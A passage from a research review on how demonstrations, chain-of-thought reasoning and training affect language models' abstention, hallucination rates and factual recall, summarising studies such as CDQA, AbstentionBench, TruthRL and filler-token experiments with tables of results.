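Demonstrations can also show a model that it may decline to answer. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested this by asking questions about a passage in the prompt, including some that the passage did not answer. One prompt contained two answerable examples. A second contained one answerable and one unanswerable example, plus an instruction on what to do if the passage had no answer. A third contained the instruction without examples. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model.

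| Dataset | Two answerable examples | Instruction only | Instruction and one unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Natural Questions | 20.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| MuSiQue | 14.5 | 67.3 | 72.1 |

The instruction accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the examples added a clear gain only on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. For another model, OPT-IML, adding examples to the instruction lowered the MuSiQue score from 54.1 to 27.5. Models may need to know that they can decline to answer, but not necessarily to see examples of declining.

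The model's 92% on SQuAD 2.0 is much better evidence that it could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones than its high score on Natural Questions is. About 69% of the questions in the Natural Questions test were unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would have an F1 of 2 × 0.69 × 1 / (0.69 + 1) = 82%. On SQuAD 2.0, where half were unanswerable, the same program would score only 67%. Without examples, the instruction also lowered exact match on answerable questions by an average of 7.1%.

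In a closed-book test, the model has no passage to check and must judge its own knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked models 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 that can be answered from Wikipedia. Adding both instructions and examples to the prompt improved GPT-3's F1 score for recognising the unanswerable questions by 27.96% over asking directly.

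A model can recognise many of these questions from their wording, so they are not unknown questions in the sense used here. The scoring also treats everything in Wikipedia as part of a model's knowledge, yet GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the "answerable" questions correctly. Honestly replying "I don't know" to some of the others would have lowered its score.

Examples can also change how often a model declines without improving its choice of questions to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) adjusts how often models refuse by varying the strength of the instruction and the share of examples answered "UNANSWERED". Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. If its examples then lead it to decline a random half, its hallucination rate falls from 60% to about 30% of the 100 questions. But it also loses about 20 correct answers, and the answers it still gives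 are correct about 40% of the time, as before.

A fair comparison therefore needs equal answer rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, made such a comparison for models trained to abstain, using three models and three factual datasets. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined. Zhang and colleagues then withheld the original models' lowest-confidence answers until the answer rates matched, and 84.6% of the withheld answers were incorrect. They measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning.

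The trained models were therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline than a good measure of confidence. A few demonstrations seem unlikely to do more than training, but nobody appears to have run the same comparison with demonstrations.

### When the examples contain a pattern to learn

Examples in a pattern-learning task contain what the model needs, while factual demonstrations usually leave out the fact in question. For example, a prompt might show 3, 5, 2 becoming 2, 5, 3 and 8, 1, 4 becoming 4, 1, 8, then give a new list that the model has to reverse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this general kind, covering grids of symbols, lists of numbers and translation into artificial languages.

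Direct answering beat CoT by an average of 5.10 points, or 20.42% of the CoT score. These figures imply average accuracies of about 30% for direct answering and 25% for CoT. On two datasets where the number of examples could be varied from 3 to 15, the gap grew with more examples. More elaborate reasoning methods did even worse than CoT.

Zheng and colleagues offer two reasons why chain-of-thought prompting does worse than direct answering. The first is that the written reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer. When they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. They also moved the model's reasoning from after the examples to before them. Accuracy was then higher than with standard chain-of-thought but still lower than with direct answering, so distance explains only part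 of the gap.

The second reason is that models are bad at putting the pattern into words. They were better at applying the correct rule when the prompt supplied it than at working it out themselves. On MiniSCAN, a small artificial language, they both worked out the rule and applied it correctly for only 5.32% of the test items, yet CoT gave the right answer for 16.65%. Many correct answers therefore came after an incorrect rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an unwritten process, like the one behind direct answers, often produces the right answer despite the faulty written reasoning.

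The evidence for this process is indirect. It is counted as successful whenever the same model answers correctly without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which shows that the model can answer the question but not how it reached its CoT answer.

Reasoning models did not clearly avoid the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly. Two other reasoning models scored 13.5% and 18.7%. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

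These results have limited bearing on factual questions beyond a model's knowledge. In the pattern tasks, the prompt contains enough information, so a model that gets them wrong has failed to learn from the examples rather than lacked facts. The examples also contained no written reasoning, unlike those in few-shot CoT. At most, the study gives a reason why CoT might weaken whatever help examples provide, such as showing the answer format.

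### A test that would separate the two explanations

To tell weak learning from missing facts, we need conditions in which the two explanations predict different results. The table sets out three.

| Test | If only the fact is missing | If the model learns poorly from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions, with and without demonstrations | Demonstrations help if the format or task is unclear | Demonstrations help little |
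| Unknown questions, with demonstrations about other facts | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Unknown questions, with the missing fact in one demonstration | Large gain | Small gain |

*Self-DC* ran only the middle test, apart from any accidental overlap between its examples and its questions. Both explanations predict the same result on that test, so its few-shot CoT scores don't support one over the other.

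FreshQA allows a rough version of the first test. Under relaxed grading, few-shot prompting multiplied PaLM's accuracy by about 1.6 on older knowledge and 1.7 on newer knowledge, though the gain in percentage points was far larger on older knowledge. We would expect this if demonstrations helped PaLM express answers it could already recall or guess, and if it had far fewer of these for recent events. The 1.7 figure is imprecise because it comes from an increase from about 11 correct answers to 19.

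Wu and colleagues came closer to comparing known and unknown facts directly. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and measured the probability it assigned to each year given the pairs before it. Once the model had seen enough pairs, the average probability settled at about 0.85. They then replaced 40 laureates with invented people. The model gave the invented birth years probabilities close to zero, but its probabilities for the surrounding laureates' birth years hardly changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates false birth years, the probabilities for nearby laureates' birth years fell sharply.

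Within a single prompt, the model had learned the task well enough to supply known birth years but still could not supply unknown ones. This is evidence that the failure need not involve weak learning of the task. But the test is artificial, because an invented person has no real birth year for a model to learn or infer. It also covers only one type of fact and does not involve written reasoning.

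The third test is the most direct, but neither *Self-DC* nor FreshQA includes it as a controlled condition. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) contains most of the prompts it needs, though it uses them to study how stable benchmark scores are. In one condition, the examples are trivial questions that convey only the format. In others, they come from a different subject, or include the test question itself with a correct or incorrect answer. Using these conditions with questions about events after a model's cutoff would show how much each kind of information contributes.

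If a demonstration repeated the test question with its answer, the model would only have to copy, so the test of reasoning would be too easy. For a compositional question, a better demonstration would supply only the missing fact. For example, if the question is whether the first AI Safety Summit took place in Africa, a demonstration could state that the United Kingdom hosted the summit, and the model would have to recall that the United Kingdom is not an African country. Models improve when documents supply missing facts, which suggests that they would pass many such tests, but none of these studies has tried supplying the facts in demonstrations.

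## How step-by-step reasoning turns abstentions into wrong answers

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, and reasoning step by step can change how often it does so. Zhao and colleagues split the hallucination rate over all questions into two parts:

hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among answered questions

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 of them wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 15%. If it reasons first, answers 80 questions and gets 56 wrong, the rate rises to 56%. Its accuracy over all 100 questions also rises, from 15% to 24%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that reasoning had helped. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so the extra correct answers to questions beyond its knowledge must come from guessing or inference.

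### Abstention on recent Chinese news

GPT-4's results on CDQA (Chinese Dynamic Question Answering) follow this pattern. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Let LLMs Take on the Latest Challenges!*, built the dataset mostly from recent news. One language model picked out names and other short phrases from articles, and GPT-4 wrote a question that each phrase would answer. Human annotators accepted 44.6% of these questions and reworked about half of those. The finished set has 1,339 questions, sorted, like FreshQA's, by how often their answers change.

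CDQA mixes questions beyond a model's knowledge with questions about facts it may have learned. For example, one question is which ancient Chinese city site UNESCO recently recognised as World Heritage. The answer, Liangzhu, joined the list in 2019, so GPT-4 could have learned it.

Xu and colleagues asked the model to answer directly (the plain prompt), to analyse the question step by step first (the CoT prompt), or to rephrase and expand the question first. They scored responses by F1-recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and averaged the scores over only the questions the model answered. The table shows GPT-4's results without documents. The last column is the product of the two before it, so every abstention scores zero.

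| Questions | Prompt | Answer rate | Score on answered questions | Score over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | Plain | 13.5% | 35.1 | 4.7 |
| Fast-changing | Rephrase | 37.3% | 29.1 | 10.9 |
| Fast-changing | CoT | 82.9% | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Slow-changing | Plain | 25.4% | 33.8 | 8.6 |
| Slow-changing | Rephrase | 54.6% | 28.3 | 15.5 |
| Slow-changing | CoT | 86.7% | 19.8 | 17.2 |
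| Never-changing | Plain | 56.1% | 54.4 | 30.5 |
| Never-changing | Rephrase | 72.5% | 54.9 | 39.8 |
| Never-changing | CoT | 56.1% | 48.2 | 27.0 |

On slow-changing questions, CoT more than tripled GPT-4's answer rate, and the model's score on answered questions fell from 33.8 to 19.8. The added answers alone could explain this drop. If GPT-4 still scored 33.8 on the questions it had answered before, it would average about 14 on the ones it newly answered. Most of the new answers would then be wrong, but enough would be correct to double its score over all questions.

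DeepSeek-67B-Chat, an open-weight model, answered every question under every prompt, so it had no abstentions for CoT to change. Its score on slow-changing questions was almost the same with the plain prompt (37.2) as with CoT (37.0).

Whether CoT helped GPT-4 depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If we treat the F1-recall score as the share of correct answers, CoT gave 8.6 more correct answers per 100 slow-changing questions and 52.7 more wrong ones. CoT therefore raises the total only if c is below 8.6 / 52.7 = 0.16, or about a sixth of what a correct answer earns. The real threshold may be lower, because F1-recall ignores extra words and so favours longer responses.

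Demonstrations had a similar effect on GPT-4. With the plain prompt and no documents, its average answer rate rose from 31.7% without demonstrations to 52.2% with five and 64.7% with sixteen, while its score on answered questions fell. GPT-4 may have followed the pattern of the demonstrations, which were ordinary questions with answers.

ChatGPT's score also fell as Xu and colleagues added demonstrations, but its answer rate stayed between 95% and 97%, so answering more questions can't explain the drop. The open-weight models already answered nearly every question, and their scores improved with more demonstrations.

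Search results reversed the effect of CoT on abstention. With ten Google results in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 96.5% of slow-changing questions under the plain prompt and 90.4% under CoT. Its score on the questions it answered rose from 68.4 to 74.7 with CoT. Its score over all questions was nearly the same (66.0 and 67.5), but wrong answers fell from about 31 to 23 per 100 questions. The CoT prompt included five demonstrations and the plain prompt had none, but CoT also raised the score and lowered the answer rate when neither prompt included demonstrations.

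### Longer reasoning in 14 models

CDQA compared answers with and without written reasoning, and GPT-4 is not a reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning on 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the developers' settings to control how much nine of the models reasoned. For the other five, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning.

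The questions came from three closed-book tests, SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly look up. FRAMES questions often require several facts, for example which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Zhao and colleagues instructed most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those two declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

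Accuracy changed little for most models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, mainly because the smallest reasoning allowance often cut them off before they finished.

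Hallucination rates moved much more, and not always in the same direction. The table gives the approximate change on SimpleQA as reasoning grew longer.

| Model | Change in hallucination rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −12 |

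Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two levels of reasoning effort to find out where the new hallucinations came from. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations on SimpleQA were answers to questions it had declined at low reasoning effort. The share was above 85% on the other two tests.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A hallucination counted as new only if the model had previously declined the question or answered it correctly, and when a model gets few questions right, most of the questions in that group are ones it declined. The totals are stronger evidence, because if accuracy barely changed while hallucinations rose by 25 points, gpt-oss-20b must have answered about 25 more questions in every hundred.

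The models that hallucinated less with longer reasoning did so mostly by abstaining more often. Of the SimpleQA questions on which Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined to answer 88.8% of such questions. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more likely to answer or more likely to abstain, but it did little for accuracy in either case.

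Turning on reasoning had larger effects than extending it. This table splits the SimpleQA results into the two parts of the identity, first without reasoning and then with a small amount.

| Model | Answer rate | Error rate among answered questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% → 62.7% | 84.6% → 64.8% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% → 70.5% | 69.8% → 68.2% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
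| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% → 72.2% | 62.0% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 33.3% | 95.3% → 90.1% | 77.1% → 30.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated more mainly because it answered many more questions, while Qwen3-8B hallucinated less mainly because it answered far fewer. Neither model's error rate on the questions it answered changed much. Only GPT-5 mini both abstained more and became much more accurate when it did answer.

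When the limit on reasoning tokens is low, a model may abstain because its reasoning was cut off rather than because it recognised that it didn't know the answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still trying to recall the amount of a bail bond when its reasoning stopped, and it replied that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and gave a wrong amount.

Changes that don't lengthen a chain of thought can also have large effects. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was above 90% without the instruction to answer only when sure. Sampling 15 answers and taking the most common one lowered the hallucination rate in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This drop, too, came mostly from models abstaining more often, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric.

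### Signs of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for something one already believes. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of it in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had honoured a researcher. At low reasoning effort, the model went through a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list on the AAAI website that it could not access, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

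The final wrong answer first appeared earlier in the reasoning at high effort than at low effort. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answers also recurred more often in longer reasoning, frequently with invented supporting details.

At high effort, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned the wrong answer 17.2% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 45.7% in the shorter version. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the first mention came after about three times as many tokens. The earlier relative position therefore doesn't show that the model settled on an answer sooner. Much more text also followed the first mention at high effort. This fits confirmation bias, but it would also happen if the model repeatedly checked its first guess. Measuring the same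 positions for correct answers would help separate the two explanations, because harmless checking should look similar whether the guess is right or wrong.

### Answering after noticing a gap

Reasoning models also answer questions after writing that they lack the information they need. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. Each minute after the sixteenth costs 20 cents, but the question leaves out the price of the first 16. If that price is r dollars a minute, the call costs 16r + 4 dollars, and reasoning can't determine r. Models often notice this within a few sentences, then assume a price and give an exact total anyway.

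Qwen3-4B identified the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions in their tests, then gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of the questions where it had done so. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the same problem in two other models. A second language model read each response and judged whether the reasoning recognised that something was missing. The abstention rate then splits into two parts:

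abstention rate = detection rate × share of detected cases in which the model abstains

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained in 41.1% of those cases, or 18.6% of all incomplete questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both models missed about half of the gaps and answered anyway in most of the cases where they found one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

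Training models to reason appears to contribute to the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better at abstaining.

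*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions did better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning models did worse. The reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning. The two versions of a model may differ in more than their reasoning training, so these comparisons don't fully isolate its effect.

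In the same study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions, and probably more.

Instruction-trained models tend to favor answering over abstaining even before they write anything. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this tendency inside ten such models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the difference between a model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and its score for the most likely first token of an abstention, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, this difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

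The models carried information about which questions they could answer. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5% of the model's components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act in later ones, where they are often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier components. Layers are the successive stages of computation for each token, so "earlier" here does not mean earlier in the written reasoning.

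When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the components that favour answering by ten, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. Multiplying the output of the components that favour abstaining by as much as 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones. At multipliers of three or less, however, the two groups had effects of about the same size, so the difference shows up mainly under extreme changes. The experiment also measures the models before they reason, so it may explain why they lean towards answering but not how a chain of thought strengthens or weakens that tendency.

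Most of this evidence concerns questions that can't be answered from the prompt, or that nobody can answer. If the price of a phone call is missing, the question itself shows the gap. Gaps in a particular model's knowledge are probably harder to detect, because the wording of a question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" doesn't show whether the model learned the answer.

### Training that rewards guessing

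Li and Gu attribute the habit of answering instead of abstaining to training that mostly rewards a final answer. Training that gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same reward encourages guessing, as the usual test scoring does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a reward much like this.

Giving abstention its own reward changes the incentive. TruthRL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues tested on closed-book questions, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen amount a for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only if:

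p > (1 + a) / 2

With a = 0.5, the model should answer if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 50% with a = 0 and 25% with a = −0.5, so lowering a should lead to many more answers.

The size of the reward for abstaining had little effect on how often the models answered. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions after training with either of the two higher rewards and 73.9% with the lowest. Across three models and three datasets, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. A better reward can therefore discourage guessing without giving developers much control over how often the model answers.

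Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rewards matter. They trained their two models on complete and incomplete problems and gave the models a point for abstaining on the incomplete ones. The abstention rate on incomplete problems rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Li and Gu's two-sentence instruction tells the model to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and to abstain if it is not. They also trained the model to behave as if it had received this instruction when it had not. At each token, the training reduced the difference between the model's probabilities without the instruction and those of a frozen copy that had it. Ten updates on the payphone question were enough to change the model's behaviour on other subjects.

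Gu and colleagues used a more demanding method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first writes a verdict on whether the question contains enough information. If the verdict is no, the model must stop reasoning and abstain. The table compares these methods with instructions alone.

| Study and model | Remedy | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
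| Li and Gu, Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| | Instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| | Training on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Instruction | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Instruction | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |

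Qwen3-4B scored 11.3 points higher on unanswerable questions with training than with the instruction, but 3.2 points lower on answerable ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the trained model is better only when more than 3.2 / (11.3 + 3.2) = 22% of questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, training on one question worked less well than the instruction.

After training, Qwen3-4B answered 4.5% of the questions in which it had detected missing information, down from 42.7%. Its internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responded to missing information, not how well it detected it.

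These methods may not work for missing facts. In the Judge-Then-Solve training, a wrong answer to a complete question earned no points for correctness, while abstaining lost a point. The Oasis question is complete, so a model that had never learned where the band first played would score higher by guessing than by abstaining. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method depends on the model showing some uncertainty when instructed to abstain, and that factual errors without such uncertainty would still require a stronger teacher or retrieved documents.

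Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices what is missing. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

A model that notices the gap in its fifth sentence but correctly abstains only after 20 sentences receives a reward of 0.625, when stopping at the fifth would have given it 1. Across four small models, this training raised correct abstentions by 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%), shortened the reasoning by 44% on average, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points.

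Other remedies leave the model unchanged and add a separate check on whether to use its answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components they had identified, and the share of correct decisions about whether to answer rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. Unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. These averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions.

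Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, propose a method that has a language model reconstruct the question from the reasoning alone, then abstains if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Averaged over nine datasets, it made the right choice between answering and abstaining 76.2% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 64.8% for the best alternative. It requires an additional reconstruction and several comparisons for each question. It is also less suited to cases where the model doesn't know a fact, since the model could reason about the right question and still invent an answer.

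The best-supported remedy for closed-book factual questions comes from Zhang and colleagues, who first trained models only to answer accurately, then withheld answers that scored low on a separate confidence measure. Their strongest version used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. At the same answer rates, it made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Developers can also change how often the model answers by moving the confidence threshold, without retraining it.

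The probe requires answers already marked as correct or incorrect. A measure based on agreement between repeated answers doesn't need these labels, but it requires several responses to every question. Neither method comes close to removing hallucinations. With the threshold set to match TruthRL's answer rates under a zero reward for abstaining, the models answered about 56% of questions on average, and about 26% of those answers were still wrong.

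## How a chain of thought recalls facts and how its errors spread

Reasoning can help a model produce a fact that it has stored but can't recall directly. This happens even with questions that have no steps to work through, so splitting a question into parts can't be the whole explanation. But a false statement in the reasoning can lead to more errors, because the model builds each sentence on the earlier ones.

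### Recall with reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so each model had the same stored facts in both conditions. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for single facts such as who wrote a given book.

They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. If a model gives n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate is:

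pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question. If two of the 100 are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, while pass@k with a large k shows whether the model can reach the correct answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, often by more at large k than at k = 1. It nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified in some cases. The less accurate models gained more in relative terms.

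One correct answer in 100 attempts can also be a lucky guess. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 24% chance of getting a given birthday right at least once in 100 attempts. The researchers reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing question types with many possible answers.

Calderon and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a model has to answer four questions about a fact correctly most of the time. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had apparently not stored. The models may have inferred some of the facts in the second group from other facts, or the test may have failed to detect that they had stored them.

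Calderon and colleagues also found that models were more consistently correct with reasoning on when they answered the same question repeatedly. This counts against another explanation they considered, that reasoning only makes a model's answers more varied and so gives it more chances to be right.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for those from the most-visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and 12 on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce.

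### Filler text in place of reasoning

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Extra tokens before the answer therefore allow more computation, even if the text is meaningless. To test whether this extra computation helps recall, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer.

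| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler text of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The figures for full reasoning exclude 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other figures. Still, filler text seems to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When the researchers took larger values of k into account, filler of any length fell short of full reasoning.

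Training might have made the model better at answering in its reasoning mode, whatever the reasoning contained. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues used the phrase only once. The model did worse than with the repeated phrase, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped up to 2,048 tokens, but performance then declined steadily as the filler grew to 16,384.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from a row of dots, but they tested arithmetic on models without reasoning training. That training may have taught newer models to use the extra tokens.

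In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. Its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. Long filler also led to 2018, while the single phrase led to a wrong answer. This one case could be luck because the two years are so close, but it shows how reasoning with no useful content might still help.

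### Recalling related facts first

The content of the reasoning can help as well. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model list the facts in each chain of thought, then remove any that restated the question or gave away the answer. Giving the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. Meaningless text of about the same length did considerably worse. They call the benefit from recalled facts factual priming.

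For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the fact about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list. It again answered Birendra. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This example is close to completing a list, and other related facts may help less directly.

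Some of the facts still mentioned the answer in another context, which could have served as a hint. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the model improved less but still did much better than with filler.

All of this is consistent with the limit that Zhao and colleagues derived from information theory, because the related facts came from the model's own weights.

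### Training models to recall facts

If models store facts that they can't easily recall, training might make recall easier. Two studies tested this with reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards a model for correct answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model that writes out its reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer without writing out reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

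| Study and model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hewitt, gpt-oss-20b | 60.1 → 70.0 | 30.7 → 34.9 | – | 3.5 → 4.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

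Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, so their other columns show how much of the improvement carried over to other datasets. Yang and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on each dataset. They removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training.

Ma and Hewitt first tested whether current reasoning models already reason well about facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall by only 0.8 points on average across four models, while forcing the models to skip their reasoning lowered recall by 6.9 points. They conclude that models don't do their best factual reasoning by default, whereas in mathematics the instruction doesn't help. But the instruction raised GPT-5.2's mathematics score by 1.2 points, about as much as its score on factual questions, so this contrast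 doesn't hold for the strongest model they tested.

Training lengthened gpt-oss-20b's average reasoning only from 94 to 107 tokens. Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in the reasoning. When training turned a wrong answer into a right one, the correct answer often simply appeared earlier in the text.

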